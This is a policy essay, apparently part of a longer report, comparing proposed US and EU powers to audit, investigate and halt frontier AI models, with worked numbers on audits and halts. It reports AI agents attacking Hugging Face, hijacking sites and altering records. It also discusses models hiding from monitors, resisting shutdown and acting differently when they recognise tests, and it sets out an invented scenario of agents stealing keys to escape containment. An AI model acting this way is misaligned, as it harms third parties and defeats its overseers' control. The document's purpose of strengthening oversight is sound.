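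A board also has to learn about incidents. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites, which OpenAI had not previously disclosed. Markey's bill would set up a voluntary, anonymous system for reporting near misses. This would suit engineers who want to admit mistakes, but it would not require companies to disclose incidents. OpenAI's agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, and OpenAI could still have kept quiet about them under such a system.

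Both boards would deal mainly with cyber incidents, which include the Hugging Face attack but not every AI danger. For example, neither board would clearly have authority to investigate if a model helped someone make a biological weapon without breaking into a computer. An incident entirely inside an AI company might also fall outside their scope unless they treated it as a near miss.

Two smaller features of the NTSB would be easy to copy. The government must answer the board's recommendations, and the board's reports can't be used in suits for damages. Under the ROOT CAUSE Act, reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability. This protection is weaker because a plaintiff's lawyer might still quote a review in a suit.

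Publishing findings is harder for AI than for aviation. On 5 November METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said that revealing what drove the speed-up would help others go faster. That concern is fair, and a public board could address it by giving Congress the full report, hearing the company's objections, and then deciding for itself what to leave out of the public version.

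### The FRONTIER Act's auditors

An accident board normally starts work after something has gone wrong, while auditors could look for faults beforehand. The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Representative Lori Trahan, would impose more duties on AI developers as they grow. Her office's *Section-by-Section Summary* sets out three tiers, with revenue and spending measured over the previous 36 months.

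| Tier | Who belongs to it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly compliance audit |
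| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Retain an independent verification organisation |

An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body licensed by government to assess a developer's safety practices. The yearly audit checks whether a company complied with its framework, while an IVO would continuously assess whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the IVOs, which could see unredacted records at any time. A developer that broke the rules on IVOs could be fined up to $1 million per violation per day.

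An IVO that concluded a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Commerce Secretary, who could issue an emergency order. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An IVO at OpenAI in July might not have made a referral over the damage to Hugging Face alone, but it could have argued that the agents' behaviour suggested a much worse attack was possible.

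The bill would ask IVOs to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an IVO values a model's benefits at $40 billion and a catastrophe at $1 trillion. The model passes as long as the chance of catastrophe is below 4%. If the developer persuades the IVO that the benefits are worth $80 billion, the limit rises to 8%, even though the model is no safer. How much risk to accept is a political decision, as it is with nuclear power. Congress or the Commerce Department could set the limit, and IVOs could judge only whether a developer had met it.

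The thresholds may also become outdated quickly. The Under Secretary could raise them by rule, but the summary mentions no power to lower them. If cheaper training methods let a small company build a dangerous model, the company could stay below the tier that requires an IVO.

### How far does this resemble the FAA's delegation to Boeing?

In both systems, people outside government make safety judgments because the government has too few experts to make them all. Officials would then depend on those people for much of their information. An Under Secretary with a small staff could license an IVO and read its reports but still be unable to tell when it had missed something, as happened to the FAA with MCAS.

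But an IVO would be more independent than Boeing's designees in one respect. Its staff would not be the developer's employees, so a manager at the developer could not deny them a promotion. An IVO with several clients could also compare their practices, which a Boeing designee cannot do.

An IVO's opinion would also have less legal effect than a designee's finding, which can count towards an aircraft's approval. A developer would not need an IVO's consent to release a model, but a lenient IVO could still do harm by reassuring officials who might otherwise have looked for themselves. AI also still lacks the kind of detailed standards that aviation designees apply.

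The bill requires developers to "retain" an IVO. A company that retains an auditor normally chooses and pays it, and the summary mentions no other source of money. Gujarat's old system is a closer comparison here than Boeing, because its auditors were separate firms with official approval. Few AI companies would reach the top tier, so an IVO that lost one client could lose much of its income.

The bill's main safeguard against this is a yearly report from Congress's audit office, GAO, to Congress on the IVO market and the auditors' independence from the AI industry. GAO could discover that developers were dismissing strict auditors, but it could only recommend a remedy. In Gujarat, the regulator knew that the audit reports were unreliable, but nothing improved until someone else chose and paid the auditors.

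The 2020 aviation reforms suggest several additions:

- The Commerce Department could approve the individuals who lead each assessment, as the FAA approves designees, instead of licensing only the organisation.
- Developers could have to tell their IVO promptly about major changes to a model's training or monitoring. Access to every record is of limited use to auditors who don't know that something has changed.
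- Government experts could examine a new kind of danger themselves before leaving it to IVOs, much as the FAA must now check assumptions about pilots before delegating a safety assessment.
- The law could forbid developers to put pressure on auditors, and require them to report every complaint to the Under Secretary.

None of these would fix the problem of payment, which the aviation reforms left alone.

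### Who should pay, and should government do the work itself?

Auditors could be paid with money from outside the AI industry. METR already relies on donors, apart from the free computing that companies give it. But donations may not cover continuous assessment of several very large developers, and donors can have their own views on AI. Taxpayers could fund the work instead, but Congress would set the budget each year and could cut it after an unwelcome report.

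A fixed fee on every very large developer, paid into a common fund, would be more stable. The money would still come from the industry, but no company could reduce its payment by getting a better report. The Under Secretary could then assign IVOs to developers and have a second team repeat a sample of the IVOs' tests without notice. This would closely follow the Gujarat experiment, although repeating a test of a monitoring system is easier than rechecking a judgment about catastrophic risk.

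Supporters of private auditing argue that government cannot hire enough specialists to do the work. Another House proposal, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would have the government's AI testing centre certify IVOs to audit developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Those auditors would check compliance with the bill's transparency requirements, a narrower task than deciding whether a model is safe enough.

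Representative Josh Gottheimer argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews, as MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports. His bill, the American AI Security Act, would make developers give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The agency would have 30 days to test a model, with a possible 30 more, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before releasing it. If the government missed the deadline, the developer could release the model.

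The point about clearances is strong for some tests. Judging whether a model helps someone build a nuclear or biological weapon can require secret knowledge, and an auditor without it might not recognise a dangerous answer. The government could give clearances to some private auditors, as it does to defence contractors. An NSA review before release would reveal little about how a company uses its models internally, but an IVO with continuous access could keep monitoring that use, so the two would work better together than either would alone.

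### The bills after the November elections

All of these bills were still proposals after the elections. Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act on 18 November. Markey, a Democrat, had introduced his bill in the Senate. Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler introduced theirs on 10 November, and the House referred it to two committees. The FRONTIER Act and the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act had not become law either.

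Any bill that has not become law by the end of the current Congress on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and a sponsor who is still in office would have to introduce it again. The two accident board bills show that members of both parties want some kind of investigation but disagree about how independent it should be.

States have passed laws on the safety of the most capable AI models, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Trahan's office says the FRONTIER Act's limit on state laws is aimed at statutes like these. The bill would stop states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident reporting duties on developers in this area, but state attorneys general could receive audit reports and enforce the federal rules.

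Developers would benefit from a single set of requirements. But if the federal auditors proved lenient, no state could order a stricter audit. State and federal bank examiners produced stricter results when they worked together, which is an argument for letting states keep their own auditors.

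## What would an authority need to halt an AI system on its own evidence?

An authority would need the legal power to stop a model within hours, and evidence about the model that its developer does not control. The European Union has had an enforceable power to withdraw models since August 2026, and two bills in the US House of Representatives would create faster powers. The European law also lets officials test a model themselves, which neither American bill clearly allows before a halt. All three depend heavily on developers to report incidents, and the American bills would generally give them three to 15 days to do so.

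### Three halting powers

Articles 92 and 93 of the EU's AI Act let the European Commission, acting mainly through its AI Office, evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale or use. In the U.S. House of Representatives, section 8 of the proposed *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency orders. The proposed *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), also a House bill, would give a similar power to the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the director of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

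| | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding required | To order safeguards, an evaluation that raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk; to restrict or withdraw a model, only that this is necessary and appropriate | The model's development, release or internal use presents an imminent catastrophic risk | An incident of a listed kind has occurred |
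| Who decides | European Commission | Commerce Secretary, after consulting the Under Secretary for AI Security | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Length of an order | No limit in the two articles | 45 days at most for a provisional order; 90 days for a final one, renewable | No limit |
| Review | EU courts | A hearing at the department, then a federal court, but only once there is a final order | A petition to the department within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court |
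| Highest fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is more | $10 million per violation per day, with up to ten years in prison for wilful violations | $20 million a day |

### Testing first, under the EU's law

The Commission would normally begin by asking a developer for documents. If these do not show whether the developer is complying with the law, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, which is a risk of serious harm across the EU from the most capable models. A panel of independent scientists can prompt such an evaluation by sending a formal alert to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission can demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other means, including access to the source code.

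Article 93 then lets the Commission request that the developer reduce the risk, restrict the model's availability or withdraw it. The Commission can fine a developer that ignores the request.

The right to test a model gives the Commission an advantage over the British and American testing bodies, which rely on companies' consent. The procedure is less suited to an emergency, because a developer normally gets at least ten working days to comment before the Commission imposes a measure. The Commission can skip this step if the matter is urgent. The powers also mainly concern models on the EU market. They may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on an experimental model.

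### Emergency orders under the FRONTIER Act

Suppose an IVO warns the Commerce Secretary that a model could take down a power grid. The bill sets out the following steps:

1. The Secretary makes a preliminary determination and issues a provisional order, which takes effect when the developer receives it. The developer must first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time.
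2. Within three days, the Secretary sends Congress the order and its preliminary basis.
3. The developer has ten days to ask for a hearing. The department must decide within 30 days, show the developer the information it relied on and prove that adequate evidence supports the order.
4. To keep the model offline for longer, the Secretary issues a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. The department publishes it, with redactions for matters such as national security.
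5. Each order states what would get it lifted. If the developer applies to have it lifted, the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

An order can cover training and internal use as well as release. It also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, so a developer could not escape it by making a close copy.

The bill's definition of a catastrophic risk sets a minimum level of harm but no minimum probability. One Secretary could halt a model over a 1% chance of disaster and another could wait for near certainty, as NRC officials did at Davis-Besse. Requiring the Secretary to publish a probability estimate would at least let others see which standard the Secretary had applied.

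The bill's evidence requirements are also weaker than they first appear. The Secretary must prepare a technical assessment only if the department has already published methods for judging such risks, and a provisional order does not need one. Until a final order follows, courts may review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. The suspension of Anthropic's models in June lasted 18 days. The Secretary could order a halt of that length and withdraw it before any court could consider whether the evidence was adequate.

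The bill would still prevent some of what happened in June, because the Secretary would have to describe the danger and tell Congress the basis for the order. The bill would also become the only lawful way for the government, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. But an administration could try to avoid this rule by giving a different reason for the restriction, such as the risk that a model would reach a hostile country.

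### The AI Kill Switch Act

Lieu's bill covers companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue from AI systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop. These companies would have to keep the technical ability to stop a model from running, cut off users and shut the system down. The FRONTIER Act would punish a developer that disobeyed an order, but it does not expressly require developers to prepare for one.

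The Homeland Security Secretary could act after any of four kinds of incident:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage
- concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

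Only the second requires actual harm, so the department could sometimes act before anyone was hurt. The fourth is very broad and could cover a programming agent that changed a safety setting without permission, which may be a small fault or the first sign of something serious. The main protection against a needless shutdown is that the order must be proportionate to the incident.

The bill excludes incidents during structured testing. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that the law did not apply. The department could have replied that the exclusion ended when the agents left the controlled environment, but it should not have to settle that argument during an attack. The bill could end the exclusion upon any contact with outside systems.

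After an order, the company must preserve the model and its operating data, and the department must verify by audit or inspection that the company has complied. A petition for reconsideration doesn't suspend the order, and if the department doesn't answer within five days, the petition fails. These rules keep a dangerous system offline while the company contests the order, but they also let officials keep a mistaken order in place by not answering the petition.

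### Too many duties for a new office

Critics doubt that the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary would have the capacity for the job. The new office would have 180 days to write rules on developers' safety frameworks, on licensing IVOs and on which changes to a model require a new assessment. It would also have to set up confidential reporting channels and review every report developers submit. Yet the bill creates the post only through a definition, which states that the Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary. It authorises no budget and no special pay for experts, and the fees it allows would cover only the cost of registering developers.

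A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would have authorised $100 million a year for three years for the government's AI testing centre, and let the centre pay technical experts more than the normal government pay scale allows.

Congress could still fund the new office through its yearly spending bills, despite the missing budget. But the deadlines would start at once, and in an emergency the same few people might have to assess the danger, prepare evidence for a hearing and test the developer's repair. If so, the office would probably rely on the IVO's report or the developer's.

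### Amodei's statement of 30 November

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), outlines five principles for legislation on the most capable models. Under the second, the government could block both the release of a model and its internal training or use if these posed an unacceptable risk to the public. Amodei wants "a well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*).

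This goes further than his essay of 10 June, published two days before the government took two of Anthropic's models offline. Turan's *US government should have authority to block dangerous AI models* (2026) reports that he wrote in the essay that the release of unsafe models should be "blocked or reversed". According to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026), he limited the power to four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He also wanted guarantees against political favouritism.

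The fifth of the November principles may be easier to apply in a crisis. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) explains that authorities could stop a model's training or use if it reached a set level of capability without meeting the safety and security standards for that level. Officials would then have to show only that a safeguard was missing, which is much easier than showing that a catastrophe was imminent. Japan's regulator applied the same kind of rule when the Sendai reactors had to shut down because they lacked a backup facility by the deadline. Someone would still have to set the capability levels and measure each model against them.

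Amodei's support for these halts is more credible because his company would be subject to them. But Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, so it would benefit from a law that slowed its competitors as well. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that he wants federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed, whereas the FRONTIER Act would block new state rules on auditing and incident reports.

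Some critics think a power to halt individual models is not enough. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI too powerful for humans to control. Under a ban, officials would not have to judge each emergency, but they would still need their own evidence to establish which models were that powerful.

### An AI commission on Japan's pattern

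Japan's nuclear regulator has a small commission and its own technical staff, and the law stops the Prime Minister from overruling its technical judgments in an emergency. An AI authority could copy all three. Its commissioners would need experience in machine learning, computer security and running critical systems. Its staff would test models themselves, because Japan's regulator missed the fraud at Hamaoka when it checked only the company's own simulations.

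The FRONTIER Act does almost the opposite of the Japanese law. The Commerce Secretary appoints the Under Secretary and must consult them, but doesn't need their agreement. In Europe, the AI Office is part of the Commission department that promotes the European AI industry, a milder form of the conflict of interest that Japan's old regulator had.

The United States could not fully copy the Japanese protection, because after the Supreme Court's June ruling the President could probably dismiss the commissioners. Congress could instead try to protect the commission's finding by having it publish its estimate of how likely the danger was and how much harm it could do. The Secretary would decide whether to halt the model and give reasons in writing. The Secretary would then find it hard to disguise a decision about acceptable risk as a technical one.

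The same arrangement would help prevent political misuse. The Secretary could act at once in an emergency, but the order would lapse after, say, three days unless the commission confirmed that technical evidence supported it. A President could still appoint compliant commissioners, and a court might object to giving the commission a veto over the Secretary. Even so, a commission that had to publish its evidence would find it harder to support an order made to punish a company.

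### Access to models and the computing power to test them

The commission would need a working copy of each powerful model before an emergency, because arranging access during one could take days. Companies reasonably worry that every extra copy gives thieves another target. The commission could keep its own locked machines inside each company's data centre and run the model there. The model would never leave the building, and the commission's staff would choose the tests and keep the results. This protects the model better than sending a copy to a government laboratory, but the law would have to stop the company from switching off the machines or secretly replacing the model.

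Testing for rare behaviour takes a lot of computing power. Suppose an agent tries to escape in one run out of 1,000. A tester would need about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one attempt, because the chance of seeing none is 0.999^3,000, or about 5%. A developer that ran a million such tasks a week would see about 1,000 attempts each week if it looked for them.

Testing is harder if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten and behaves well in all of those, the tester needs about 30,000 runs. More realistic tests would help, but the tester could never be sure how many the model had recognised.

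An emergency halt should therefore rest mainly on records of what a system has already done. A model that notices it is being examined can't go back and change how it behaved earlier. It may be able to alter the records, as some of OpenAI's agents did, so the best evidence would come from network equipment and billing systems that the model can't change.

### A live feed of incidents

The NRC's data link with nuclear plants is a good starting point for an AI feed, but an AI feed would have to run all the time. The NRC's link begins sending data only after plant staff declare an emergency. OpenAI took about a week to discover that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so a link that waited for a declaration would have sent nothing while the attack was under way.

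For each powerful model, the feed could show how many agents were running, which outside systems they contacted, whose accounts they used and which monitors were off. It would not need to include customers' conversations, and omitting them would protect privacy and make the feed less useful to a spy. The feed would still be sensitive, because it would show an attacker where the monitoring was weak.

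The feed should also include data that do not pass through the developer's monitors. Otherwise the commission would miss whatever the developer missed. Cloud providers could report unusual traffic directly to the commission, and companies could report suspected attacks the same way.

### Staff and exercises

Someone would have to watch and understand the feed. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that it is important to have "AI expertise that is not owned by AI companies". A week has 168 hours, so keeping one specialist on duty at all times takes about five people working 35-hour weeks, before allowing for holidays and illness. Keeping three on duty, to cover network security, monitoring and model behaviour, would take at least 15. The commission would need more people for inspections and laboratory tests.

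The authority would have to pay its technical staff enough to keep them. It could not match the industry's largest pay packages, but special salaries like those the NRC gives its inspectors would narrow the gap. People on short postings from universities and companies would bring recent experience, though they should not judge a former or future employer.

Unannounced exercises would show whether a halt works. The commission could tell a developer to stop a group of harmless test agents, then measure how long it takes for all of them to stop. A company might be able to cut off its customers in minutes but need hours to find every agent running internally.

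Exercises would also help the commission estimate for itself how much harm a halt would do. It could ask hospitals, banks and other large users to work for an hour without a model and record what failed. Under Lieu's bill, the Homeland Security Secretary would consider requiring plans to move such users to a backup system or an earlier version of the model. If the move worked in an exercise, a real halt would do less harm, and the commission could reasonably order one on weaker evidence.

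### A 72-hour example

This example is invented. A developer is testing 400 agents. At hour 0, a web-hosting company warns the developer that some of the agents have broken into its systems. The developer stops the test at hour 4. At hour 6, it tells the authority that the agents are contained, because its monitors show no further activity.

The developer believes this, but 40 agents are still active. They have stolen the digital keys that customers use to reach the developer's model, and the test's monitors do not cover customer traffic. The agents' programs now run on other companies' computers but still need the model for every step. The agents would stop if the developer suspended the model or cancelled the stolen keys. Otherwise, they will disable a payment network at hour 60.

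The table compares four authorities that can issue a provisional order like the one in the FRONTIER Act. Each has a different main source of evidence.

| Hour | Company reports only | Embedded inspectors | Investigation board | Own laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has the developer's statement; can order it to keep all records | Know from staff which traffic the monitors miss; can order a full count of agents | Opens an inquiry; the authority can order the developer to keep all records | Has the statement and a copy of the model; can start tests |
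| 12 | Is waiting for answers | Find that the developer stopped only 360 agents; the authority can suspend the model | Investigators are travelling to the site | Is rerunning the developer's test |
| 24 | Receives a summary that repeats the claim | Trace the missing agents to stolen keys; the authority can restore the model and block the keys | Receives the logs and starts reading them | Sees agents steal keys in the reruns; can suspend the model or make customers replace their keys |
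| 54 | Has no new evidence | Confirm that the agents have stopped | Finds that 40 agents are missing; the authority can suspend the model | Confirms from key records that the agents have stopped |
| 60 | The payment network fails; the authority suspends the model | No attack | No attack, if the authority has acted | No attack |
| 72 | Must take the developer's word that the repair works | Check the repair on site | Is still looking for the cause | Tests the repair before restoring normal access |

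All four authorities could legally suspend the model at hour 6. To see whether they should, suppose that agents are still loose in 20% of such cases, and that developers say "contained" 95% of the time when it is true and 70% of the time when it is not. Out of 100 cases, developers would say it in 76 that are contained and 14 that are not, so the chance that agents are still loose after the statement is 14 in 90, or 16%. In the example of the 100 alarms, halting became the better choice above 20%. Given the evidence it had, the first authority would therefore be right to wait, even though the payment network would fail.

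Suppose inspectors find agents missing from the count in 60% of cases where some are loose, and in 5% of cases where all are contained, because agents sometimes crash without leaving a record. Finding agents missing would then raise the chance that some are loose from 16% to 69%, which clearly justifies a halt. A complete count would lower it to 7%, and the authority could leave the model running. Independent evidence can therefore also prevent needless halts.

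The laboratory's evidence is weaker, because a rerun shows what similar agents tend to do, not what these 40 did. If reruns show key theft in 80% of cases with loose agents and 20% of cases without them, a rerun that shows theft raises the chance that agents are loose to 42%. If the model recognised the rerun as a test and behaved well, the laboratory might find nothing. An authority with evidence from both inspectors and a laboratory would put the chance at 90%, provided their errors were unrelated.

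A narrower order needs less evidence because it does less harm. If making customers replace their keys would stop the agents as well as suspending the model, with a quarter of the damage, it would be justified above a 5% chance of danger. The chance was 16% even based on the developer's statement alone. But an authority with only that statement would not know that keys were the problem, and might order the developer to keep the test switched off, which would achieve nothing.

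The example assumes faster reporting than proposed laws would require. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer would have 72 hours to report after it had good reason to believe that it had lost control of a model. It could meet that deadline and still report after the payment network had failed. The bill also sets a 24-hour deadline for incidents that pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but those reports go to the police or another law enforcement agency. Lieu's bill would allow 15 days.

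Embedded inspectors would be fast enough only if they could contact the authority directly. If an IVO concluded at hour 12 that the missing agents posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it could wait until hour 84 to tell the Commerce Secretary. The law could instead require an immediate call, with a written report to follow. An investigation board would also have to report the number of missing agents as soon as it had that number, without waiting to learn how they escaped.

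The authority could publish the count with its order, which would also help outsiders judge the order. A statement such as "The developer started 400 agents and can account for 360" reveals no trade secret and would be of little use to an attacker. The developer could respond by finding the other 40.
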